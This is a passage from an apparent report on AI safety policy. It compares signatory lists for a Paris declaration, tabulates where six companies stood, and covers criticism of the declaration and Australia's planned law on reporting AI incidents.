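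Lists of the signatories differ. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. BetaKit reports that the declaration remained open to new supporters, so some states may have signed later. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The United States and China did not sign.

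The table shows where the Forum's six members stood in November 2026.

| Company | Planned Authority | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Signed |
| OpenAI | Founder | Signed |
| Google | Founder | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Not among the founders | Signed |
| Amazon | Not among the founders | Not on either list |
| Meta | Outside the first round | Did not sign |

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration was weak. It sets no common limits on risk, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce it. Agreements like this can still make later cooperation easier, because a safety researcher who wants to share a result can point to a promise their chief executive signed. But a company can keep quiet about an incident without breaking the declaration.

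Australia's planned law would be stricter. It would require developers of the most advanced models to notify the government quickly of incidents and allow independent evaluations, with significant penalties for companies that didn't comply. Officials hadn't yet decided which companies the law would cover or when it would start. They would also have to decide what to do with the reports, which could help the government protect its own websites. Other developers would learn from the reports only if someone in government had the expertise to recognise a common fault and permission to warn them.
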